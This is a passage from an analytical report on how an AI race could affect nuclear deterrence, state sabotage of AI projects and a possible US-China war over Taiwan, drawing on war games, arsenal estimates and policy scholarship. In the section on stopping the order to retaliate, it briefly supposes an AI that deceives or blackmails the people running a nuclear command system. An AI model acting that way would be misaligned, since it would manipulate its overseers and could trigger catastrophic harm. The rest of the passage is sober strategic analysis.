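A state can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Sabotage by missile would be even more dangerous because, according to Delaney, China seemingly has no way to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was not nuclear.

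Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But a strike may not need to hit that many, since the loss of a few very large data centres could slow training considerably. Even a limited strike would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, though, so the threatened country might well doubt that anyone would order it.

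Rehman and colleagues worry more about what would happen if both sides believed the threats. They describe a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war. They also call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. In a crisis, each government would probably see its own sabotage as defensive and its rival's as an attack.

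Hendrycks and Khoja also think critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. Without clear warnings and some way to check on each other, frightened states might attack sooner and hit harder. Their reply is good if leaders already fear that a rival's AI will subjugate them. If they don't, an official policy of sabotage might create that fear. Mazarr says most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Announcing MAIM now could persuade some of them that the United States sees the competition differently.

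### Would it be safe to hold back?

A threat gives a state no reason to stop if it expects an attack anyway. Under MAIM, rivals would struggle to assure a state that they won't attack if it stops, because the same data centre can serve ordinary customers one month and train a dangerous model the next. A rival could misjudge what a state was doing and attack it even though it had given up pursuing superintelligence.

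Secret sabotage makes deterrence harder. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can deter even if nobody knows who carried out an attack, because the risk of losing a project is enough. But a government whose training run failed without explanation would not know whether a rival was responsible, or what to change to prevent another failure. It might decide that its only protection was to finish faster. Mazarr proposes instead that both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes.

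The state that holds back also needs to know that its rival will do the same. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks that if China were worried enough to use sabotage, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. Each government would then need a way to check that the other was complying.

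### Which assumptions matter most?

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), splits the argument into three premises and estimates the probability of each. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, he gives the same chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three premises hold. The table shows the probabilities of the other outcomes, calculated from the same estimates.

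| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States does not back down | 17% |

These are one researcher's judgements. Delaney acknowledges that the premises are not fully independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. Not every case in the last row would lead to war. He also notes that Russia might have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

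The first premise matters most for whether MAIM happens at all. If the chance that China expects to lose its power were 20%, the estimated chance of MAIM would fall from 25% to about 7%. Delaney says the chance that China expects this might be lower than his estimate, because influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and because China's nuclear weapons might protect it even if those methods did.

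The third premise matters most for peace. If China were 90% likely to carry out its threat, the chance of success would rise from 25% to 38%, but the chance of a confrontation in which neither side backs down would also rise, from 17% to 25%. If the United States were instead 90% likely to back down, the chance of success would also rise to 38%, while the chance of confrontation would fall to about 4%.

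Delaney thinks most Americans would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. But a president who slowed AI development under attack would look weak, and advisers who favoured confrontation might win the argument. He suggests that the government could say it was slowing down because of its own worries about AI safety, which would hide the concession much as Kennedy hid his concession over the missiles in Turkey.

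## Does nuclear deterrence hold if one side has far better AI?

A state with nuclear weapons might be able to refuse a rival's demands, however far behind its own AI had fallen. That depends on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. People who fear losing the AI race usually assume instead that the winner could force every other state to obey.

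### Why a weak state can deter a much stronger one

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, about 7% of America's, and a tiny economy. Before 1945 a state like that would have needed a powerful ally to survive a war with a major power. Today its nuclear weapons protect it fairly well, because an invader would risk losing some of its own cities. America's much larger arsenal doesn't remove that risk, and it hasn't persuaded Kim Jong Un to stop building weapons.

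Suppose that, for an invader, losing several cities would be 100 times as bad as overthrowing Kim would be good. Invading then makes sense only if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 1%. A better army or a richer economy doesn't change this unless it helps the invader prevent retaliation.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares an intense crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more may outbid a stronger one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, similarly argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States has little leverage over Moscow on the matters Russia cares about most, even though he put the American economy at about 15 times the size of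 Russia's.

In the same interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the enemy's weapons, stop the launch order from reaching them, or shoot down whatever the enemy launched.

### How many weapons would have to survive?

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates the size of each nuclear arsenal in January 2026.

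| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads available for use | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Nuclear bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia but far fewer warheads, so its deterrent should be the easiest of the three to defeat. If China armed its forces fully in a crisis, its intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles could carry about 480 warheads. If an American attack destroyed 95% of those and missile defences then stopped 90% of the remaining 24, two or three would still reach the United States. Kristensen and Korda think China's newer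 warheads mostly have yields of several hundred kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. Two or three of them could kill more than a million people if they hit large cities.

China's 132 mobile intercontinental launchers and six missile submarines are harder targets than silos, which stay in one place. The next table gives the chance that at least one of these 138 targets would survive an attack.

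| Chance of destroying each target | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 1.4 | 75% |
| 99.9% | 0.14 | 13% |

If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker would need a success rate of about 99.993% against each of China's launchers to be 99% sure of destroying them all. If every attempt depended on a single tracking system, an attacker who was 99% sure the system would work might face only a 1% risk of retaliation, but a failure could leave most of the launchers intact.

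A surprise attack in peacetime would be easier because China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. But American officials have privately told Kristensen and Korda that China's patrolling submarines, which have 12 missiles each, may carry nuclear warheads.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker might use AI to find submarines by combining faint signals that reveal little separately. Winter-Levy describes a system that would combine sonar recordings, measurements of how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and satellite radar images of a submarine's wake. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine the system found.

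Submarines are hard to detect mainly because seawater blocks radar almost completely. Navies therefore rely mostly on sound, and only low-pitched sound travels far. Submarines are also getting quieter, and shipping is making the oceans noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI can't recover a signal that never reached a sensor. The attacker would therefore need a huge number of sensors, including some in waters its enemy patrols, where the enemy could sabotage or jam them, or play recordings of submarines to create false detections. Winter-Levy cites a study of such measures and countermeasures by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. If oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior,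 Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

However, a lead in technology has made submarines vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Chinese submarines also have to pass between islands to reach the open Pacific. But their new JL-3 missiles can fly more than 10,000 kilometres, so the submarines can threaten parts of the United States from waters near China, where Chinese forces can protect them.

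Mobile launchers have less space to hide in, but they can use tunnels, bridges and camouflage nets. In the 1991 Gulf War, allied aircraft flew more than a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers and related targets, and the official American study of the air war could not confirm they destroyed a single launcher. Satellites and drones are much better now, and AI can search their images faster than people can. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons had already made it harder to protect nuclear forces by hiding or hardening them.

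After finding a launcher, the attacker would have to keep tracking it and correct the missile's aim on the way. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour during a missile's 30-minute flight could end up anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon cites, that combining so many uncertain signals may be too complex for any computer, and that decoys can make it harder. Geist may overstate the difficulty, because problems that computers can't solve exactly often have good approximate solutions, but the attacker could lose a city if an approximate solution missed one launcher.

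### Shooting down the missiles that remain

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI could greatly improve missile defence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his prediction that robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. With that many, even poor interceptors could be effective. If each independently had a 10% chance of hitting, 50 of them would stop a missile more than 99% of the time. But interceptors of the same design would often fail together, for example if a decoy fooled all of them.

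A defence would also have to be nearly perfect to make retaliation harmless. To have even a 50% chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 100, it would need a 99.3% chance of stopping each one. Golden Dome, the missile defence system the United States is planning, will cost an estimated $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

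The other side can also change how it delivers its weapons. Fearon suggests missiles that change course unpredictably, and notes that Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. In October 2025 Russia also tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, over a claimed 14,000 kilometres. A desperate state might smuggle bombs into its enemy's territory, as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia to attack airfields. That would be extremely dangerous in peacetime, because discovering one could start a war.

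### Stopping the order to retaliate

Malware could disable a country's nuclear communications or damage the weapons themselves. Such an attack would need much less new hardware than hunting submarines or building interceptors, so a sudden advance in AI might threaten command systems first.

Fearon recommends keeping command systems strictly separate from other networks and protecting radio messages with printed tables of random codes. But separation can fail, as it did when the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant even though their control systems had no internet connection. And an AI that could deceive or blackmail the people who run a command system might not need a network connection. Fearon isn't sure what could be done about that, but thinks a state facing such an AI would have even bigger problems.

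Cutting communications would probably delay retaliation rather than prevent it, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the links came back. In some countries the delay might be short. British missile submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister telling their commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

### Would there be time to respond?

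Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner, whom they quote, says the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents." Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, though the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed rival, had no way to destroy Spanish cities.

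The strongest part of this argument is that if an intelligence explosion spread to weapons research, a small lead could grow faster than rivals could respond. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worry about this because American warheads and the submarines that carry them take years to change or build. Construction of the first of the new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and was due to finish in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads usually take about ten years. The three also doubt that any change to existing weapons would fix the weaknesses AI might find. They would rather prepare many different ways to retaliate, but they accept that this could set off an arms race.

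An attacker would need time as well. Fearon points out that even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, an army would have to fund it, build it and train with it before using it. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together, so he doubts that AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The attacker could test a new sensor on its own submarines, but it could not practise destroying all of the enemy's at once.

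The defender has an easier job because it needs only a few of its weapons to survive, and adding decoys or moving weapons more often takes much less time than building a new submarine. The sceptics therefore have the better case if AI improves over several years, but they are less convincing if superintelligence arrives within months. Lalwani agrees that such a fast takeoff could change the outcome.

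### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion about the AI race by assuming that the winner dominates completely. In its model, two states decide whether to deploy AGI, and going first costs I. With probability π, the AGI works as intended and produces a prize worth V, of which the second state gets a share S. Otherwise the AGI causes a disaster that costs each state D, whichever of them deployed it. The expected results are:

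- going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is better. The paper assumes that S is close to zero. A state then prefers going first to coming second if V is greater than I/π, however bad a disaster would be. But going first brings an expected gain only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. In the "suicide region" between these two values, each state races even though it expects a net loss.

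Suppose I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 1,000, V = 100 and S = 0. Going first is then worth −130 and coming second −200, so both states race. If D were 10,000, both results would be far worse, but going first would still be better by 70.

A loser that could still retaliate would be hard to dominate, so it might keep much of what it valued most. If it kept half the prize, coming second would be worth −160 and going first −170, so neither state would have a reason to race. With these numbers, a 40% share would not be enough to stop them from racing. *Against racing to AGI* also questions whether the winner could dominate completely, and notes that the losers might eventually catch up if it couldn't.

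The result also depends on each state expecting its rival to deploy AGI even if it holds back itself. If both held back, each would get zero, which is much better than −130. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whom the paper cites, modelled the choice before a race begins and found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of going first. The suicide region therefore shows how dangerous a race could become if the loser had no deterrent and neither side expected the other to wait, but it does not show that either condition holds.

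### When a state fears for its deterrent

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than how fast it is really advancing. If Chinese leaders believed, rightly or wrongly, that American AI could find all their launchers, they might start by building more weapons.

A state that wants ten launchers to survive needs 200 if it expects an attack to destroy 95% of them, but 1,000 if it expects to lose 99%. A small change in its estimate of enemy AI could therefore justify a force five times as large, which would worsen the security dilemma.

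Fears about AI would add to a nuclear build-up that has already begun. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and SIPRI reports that some Americans want to deploy more warheads in response. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

A state could also spread its weapons out or prepare to launch them before an attack arrived. The US Defense Department believes China is developing the ability to launch early. According to Kristensen and Korda, the department says Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Launching early would save missiles in silos, but it would leave leaders very little time to check whether a warning was false.

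Leaders who fear losing communications might let military commanders launch without further orders. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority in the 1950s, for use if an attack cut them off from the president. Delegating the authority makes an attack on the leadership less useful, but increases the risk that someone will use a nuclear weapon by mistake. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but did not specify who those humans should be. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* proposes that beliefs about technological progress also affect how much risk countries will take when adding AI to their nuclear systems.

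The state with better AI could also misjudge its position. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a successful first strike could start and finish a great-power war within hours, which might tempt a leader who believed it would work. Lalwani asks whether an American president would trust an AI system that claimed to know where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. Fearon thinks such doubts make a planned first strike unlikely, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

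### Where nuclear powers might still fight

Secure nuclear forces make it very unlikely that one great power will conquer another, but they don't rule out war. Fearon thinks the risk of nuclear war grows with how much both sides care about a dispute, such as those over Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan. In such disputes, one side may use force because it expects the other to give way before the fighting becomes nuclear.

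Better AI could help a state win the early battles in such a war, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. But a nuclear power losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war, or even use a few nuclear weapons, to make its enemy stop. A large advantage in conventional fighting could therefore bring a quick victory over a rival that cares little about the outcome, or push one that cares a great deal towards using nuclear weapons.

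## Would the two sides fight over Taiwan, and do chips make that more likely?

Taiwan is the most likely place for a conventional war between the United States and China. It is a self-governing democracy of 23 million people, about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast. China's government regards it as part of China, and a 2005 Chinese law authorises force if Taiwan secedes or Beijing decides that peaceful unification has become impossible. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has had no treaty duty to defend it since the end of 1979. Taiwan's factories also make nearly all the chips that American companies use to train frontier AI.

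Chinese officials call Taiwan a domestic matter and blame American arms sales for the tension. American officials say Xi Jinping told President Biden in 2023 that he had no plan to attack in 2027 or 2035. The Pentagon warned in its 2025 report on China that Beijing could eventually see a full invasion as the only "prudent" way to unify (Focus Taiwan, *China may see full attack as best unification option*, 2025). *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that Chinese forces practised blocking ports and striking American forces in the Pacific in 2024. Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao reply in the state-owned China Daily that the Pentagon portrays China as an unstoppable threat and then denies wanting to dominate China (*A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon*, 2025).

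China's military exercises show what it could do but not whether it has decided to do it. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, the year by which Xi has told his forces to be ready.

Very few Taiwanese want early unification, and most tell pollsters that they prefer some version of the status quo. They disagree about how to keep it. The governing party stresses defence and ties with Washington, while the main opposition party, the Kuomintang, thinks more contact with Beijing would lower the risk of war. In a 2024 poll by a research institute linked to Taiwan's defence ministry, 61% thought China was unlikely to attack within five years, and about two-thirds said they would fight if it did.

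### Why totals mislead

The table compares the three militaries. The 2024 spending figures come from SIPRI, the troop numbers from the *Military Balance*, a yearly survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), and the Chinese ship and missile counts from the Pentagon's 2024 report.

| | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending, 2024 | $997 billion | $314 billion (estimate) | $16.5 billion |
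| Active troops | 1.3 million | 2 million | 170,000 |
| Warships and submarines | just under 300 | more than 370 | 26 large surface warships, plus smaller vessels |
| Aircraft carriers | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Land-based ballistic missiles with ranges up to 5,500 km | very few | about 2,700 | few |

The United States spends three times as much on its military as China does, but it has commitments in Europe and the Middle East as well as Asia, and a dollar buys more in China. China has more ships, but American ships are larger on average. The Pentagon counts about 2,400 Chinese combat aircraft. China plans to have nine carriers by 2035, according to NGAUS's *China Report*, but carriers would matter less near Taiwan, which Chinese aircraft can reach from the mainland.

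Distance changes these comparisons more than any other factor. Chinese ships can cross the strait in hours, while American ships from California need about two weeks to arrive. Navies usually need about three ships to keep one deployed far from home, because the others are in repair, in training or on the way. If the United States assigned 180 ships to the Pacific, only about 60 might be near Asia when a war began.

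American aircraft would also depend on a few bases in Japan and Guam, all within range of Chinese missiles. American forces could run out of ammunition before they ran out of ships or aircraft. CNN reported that they used about a quarter of their THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, while defending Israel for 12 days in June 2025.

Readiness is harder to measure. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that China has removed many generals and admirals and that a new vessel sank at its pier. The removals could mean that corruption has weakened the forces, or that Xi is fixing the problem.

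China would also have to carry an army across the sea, land it and keep it supplied. The defenders could succeed with a smaller force, because they would only have to sink enough of the ships.

### What happened in the invasion games

War games can take these differences into account. Players act as governments and commanders, and rules based on past battles and weapons tests decide what happens when they fight. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran one such game 24 times, simulating a Chinese invasion in 2026. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes the results, and the table gives average losses.

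| Assumptions | Result | US aircraft lost | US ships lost | Chinese aircraft lost | Chinese ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely (3 runs) | China clearly loses twice and is losing in the third | 270 | 17 | 155 | 138 |
| Favourable to China | Mostly stalemate | 484 | 14 | 327 | 113 |
| Favourable to the defenders (2 runs) | China loses both times | 200 | 8 | 18 | 129 |
| Taiwan fights alone (1 run) | China takes Taipei after ten weeks | 0 | 0 | 240 | 34 |

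In the wargame's most likely scenario, China landed troops but lost about 90% of its large landing ships, so it could not supply them. The American navy lost two aircraft carriers in each run of this scenario. About 3,000 American troops died in three weeks, according to Naval News' *CSIS Wargame*. About 90% of the aircraft the defenders lost were destroyed on the ground.

China defeated American forces only when the war game's designers set out to find what a Chinese victory would require. They assumed that Japan stayed neutral, which denied American fighters their bases there, and they removed American bombers from the fight. In that scenario, the United States lost four carriers, 43 cruisers and destroyers, and 15 submarines without saving Taiwan.

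Cancian and colleagues conclude that Taiwan can be defended only if it resists, the United States joins within days, Japan lets American forces use their bases there, and American aircraft have enough long-range anti-ship missiles. In every run of the most likely case, the United States used up its stock of about 450 of the best of these missiles within a week. The designers also assumed that a second, more plentiful missile could hit moving ships, which was uncertain. Without that ability, most runs became stalemates.

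The result also relied on generous assumptions about ship defences. In the game, only 6% to 7% of cruise missiles hit their targets on average, compared with 27% in real attacks since 1967 on ships that were alert and defending themselves. Raising the hit rate helped Taiwan's defenders, because China had far more ships exposed. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, calls a successful defence "conceivable" but doubts it can be relied on.

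The games suggest that an invasion would be a very poor gamble for China if its leaders expected the United States and Japan to fight. They do not show whether those leaders expect that. The heavy American losses in the games might persuade them that the United States would stay out.

### A blockade could spread

China could try to cut off Taiwan instead of invading. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 CSIS war games about a blockade in 2028. In 21 of them the designers fixed how much force each side could use, and in the other five the players chose.

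If Chinese coastguard ships boarded merchant vessels and Taiwan kept its forces close to home, only 13% of the merchant ships got through. Taiwan's navy and air force could defeat the coastguard, but that would pressure China to send its own navy. When China used submarines and mines, it destroyed 40% of inbound ships unless the United States intervened.

Taiwan's greatest vulnerability was its energy supply. Natural gas ran out in about ten days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks. Food could last nine months even if nothing got through. In May 2025, as CSIS was finishing the study, Taiwan closed its last nuclear plant and lost another 6% of its generating capacity.

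Deaths rose sharply as the fighting spread. In the version with submarines and mines but no American forces, 2,256 people died on Taiwan's side and 206 on China's. In a wider war, Taiwan, the United States and Japan had 20,529 deaths combined and China had 13,515, excluding people killed on land.

Two of the five games with free choices ended with American missiles striking mainland China and Chinese missiles striking Guam and Japan. With five games, the underlying rate of this outcome could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. None of the players came from China, and the organisers told them to make effective moves rather than predict what real governments would do. The games excluded nuclear weapons, though mainland strikes could make leaders fear for their nuclear forces.

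A blockade is dangerous partly because each side can see its own next step as small. At CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said China could call its action a quarantine, a form of law enforcement that is not an act of war. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities said this would make it hard for the United States to gather allies, since other countries might only have to reroute their ships. An invasion would be more violent but less ambiguous, so an unplanned confrontation seems more likely to start with China boarding ships during a blockade.

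### What would better military AI change?

AI could change the results of these games by making missiles more accurate, defences faster or cyberattacks more effective. In the CSIS invasion game, each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping an incoming missile, so two fired at each missile would let nine in every 100 through. If AI raised the chance to 80%, only four would get through. If AI helped missiles evade defences and cut the chance to 50%, 25 would. Better defences might therefore help China protect its landing ships, and better missiles would help Taiwan sink them.

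Cyberattacks might matter more. In the game, the United States could cut power to some Chinese ports once, reducing China's shipping capacity by 20% for a few days. An AI-assisted attack that closed most of the ports for two weeks could ruin an invasion. China could use similar attacks to slow American reinforcements. A country that depended on a hidden flaw in its rival's networks would also have a reason to use it early, before the rival repaired it.

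Drones in Ukraine provide the clearest battlefield evidence. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that software which steers a drone through the last part of its flight could raise the drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%, largely because jamming no longer stops it. For a 90% chance of at least one hit, an attacker needs 15 drones if each has a 15% chance of hitting, but only two if each has a 75% chance.

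Most of these drones fly only a few tens of kilometres, so they would be more useful on Taiwan's beaches than across the strait. Ukraine has hardly any large warships, but it has also used sea drones and missiles to drive much of Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. This suggests cheap weapons could help Taiwan against an invasion. They would help less against a blockade, because Taiwan would still have to bring cargo ships in safely.

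AI has also sped up targeting. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that American forces used Maven, a targeting system that included Anthropic's Claude, to help choose and rank targets in Iran, and that they struck about 1,000 in the first 24 hours. This shows that AI can help an air force plan faster, but Iran's air defences were much weaker than China's, so it doesn't show that an air force using AI could defeat China. Finding more targets to strike would also use up missiles sooner.

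In logistics, AI can predict which parts will fail or plan deliveries around damaged ports. There is little public evidence that this has changed the result of a battle. Software also can't protect parked aircraft. Concrete shelters did reduce losses in the CSIS game, and its designers estimated that building 400 of them in Japan would cost $2.4 billion, about $6 million each.

Two political scientists give reasons to doubt that the country with the best AI models will have the best AI-equipped forces. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that armed forces often fail to benefit from an invention because it costs too much or requires them to reorganise. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies made it the centre of their fleets. Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great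 Powers* (2024). He thinks technologies with many uses, such as electricity, do most to strengthen countries that spread them widely through their economies, which requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

The Pentagon promised thousands of cheap drones by August 2025 under its Replicator project but had delivered only hundreds by then. Taiwan wants to make 180,000 drones a year by 2028, up from about 10,000 in 2024. China already makes most of the world's commercial drones, but its forces have not fought a major war since 1979 and may struggle to use drones well.

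If adoption takes years, a lead of six to nine months in frontier models should have little effect on a war over Taiwan. That might change if AI systems could redesign supply chains, write military software and train their users with little human help. Even then, building the weapons would require factories, and China has the advantage in manufacturing.

### Who controls the chips?

Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking depends on which chips count as advanced. The American chip industry's association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for the most advanced class of processors in 2022. They expected this to fall to 47% by 2032, as the American share rose from zero to 28%. For the newest chips, including Nvidia's AI processors, the usual estimate is about 90%. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of these. It now produces some advanced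 chips in Arizona, but many still go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them. The rules have changed often. Washington blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Netherlands has never allowed the Dutch company ASML to sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines, which no other company makes.

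China has answered with controls on minerals. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign car plants soon had to stop work. It announced much wider controls in October, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. It also suspended a ban on selling gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, to the United States.

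Each government describes its own controls as defensive. American officials say they want to keep advanced AI out of China's armed forces, while Chinese officials say Washington wants to hold back China's whole economy. The controls give both countries something to trade in negotiations. They also encourage each country to become independent of the other, which would leave both with less to lose from war.

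### A shield or a prize?

Some Taiwanese leaders believe the chip industry protects the island. President Tsai Ing-wen wrote in 2021 that it was a "silicon shield". The shield could work in two ways. China might decide not to attack because it would lose the chips, or the United States might defend Taiwan to protect its own supply.

American export controls have given China less reason to avoid a war over Taiwan. In late 2024 TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so a war would cost China fewer of the best chips than before. But China would still lose many ordinary chips and much of its foreign trade. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's output by about 17% in the first year, compared with 7% for the United States. Losing access to chips would probably not deter a leader who was willing to accept that much economic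 damage.

America still has a strong reason to defend Taiwan, but that reason may weaken as chip production moves to Arizona. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making more chips in the United States to avoid the risks around Taiwan. Many Taiwanese worry that this would make Washington less willing to help them. In February 2026 Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice-premier, said that moving 40% of the island's chip capacity to the United States, as American officials wanted, was impossible.

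The opposite view is that chips make Taiwan worth seizing. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at a government-backed Chinese think tank, said that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, China must take Taiwan and seize TSMC. She did not speak for the government, but her remark shows that some influential people in China see the company as a prize.

If China invaded Taiwan, it would probably not capture a working chip industry. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. Even undamaged machines need spare parts, pure chemicals, software and skilled engineers, many of whom might flee. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. In the CSIS invasion games, Taiwan lost its electricity even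 when it won.

Chip production could continue through the early weeks of a blockade, because chips are light enough to export by air and Taiwan would give the factories priority for power. In the most extreme version of the blockade game, in which nothing got through, production almost stopped in the ninth week, when coal ran out.

China could gain in the AI race by stopping Taiwan's chip factories, even if it never captured them. Suppose American companies own 70 units of computing power and add 50 a year with Taiwan's help, while Chinese companies own ten and add five. After two years the American lead would be 170 to 20, or 8.5 to one. If Taiwan's production stopped, and American companies added only five a year and Chinese companies three, the lead would be 80 to 16, or five to one. In this illustrative example, losing Taiwan slows America's growth much more than China's, though America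 keeps the chips it already has.

The most worrying link between AI and Taiwan may be that a government could slow American AI by blockading the island, which would be much less likely to start a nuclear war than bombing data centres in the United States. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. Their argument is strong only if Chinese leaders expect AI to bring an enormous advantage soon, and so far there is little public sign that they do.

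Chips are probably not the main reason China might attack. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed, and shelled Taiwanese-held islands in 1954 and 1958. The United States sent warships during both crises, when Taiwan had no chip industry to protect. Chips have more effect on when a war might start and whether the United States would join it.

### Does trade keep the peace?

Bruce Russett and John Oneal argued in *Triangulating Peace* (2001) that countries that trade heavily with each other have fewer militarised disputes. They measured trade between two countries as a share of each one's economy and used the lower figure, since the less dependent country has less reason for restraint. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny replied in 2004 that disputes also reduce trade. When they allowed for this, the peaceful effect disappeared. Later work by Russett, Oneal and Håvard Hegre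 found the effect again with a different model, so it is probably real on average, but whether a study finds it depends on the method.

This research measures trade in dollars, so it applies poorly to chips. US trade in goods with China was about 2% of the US economy in 2024, but losing a small amount of rare earths could still stop a factory. The measure also omits Taiwan's role as a supplier to both countries.

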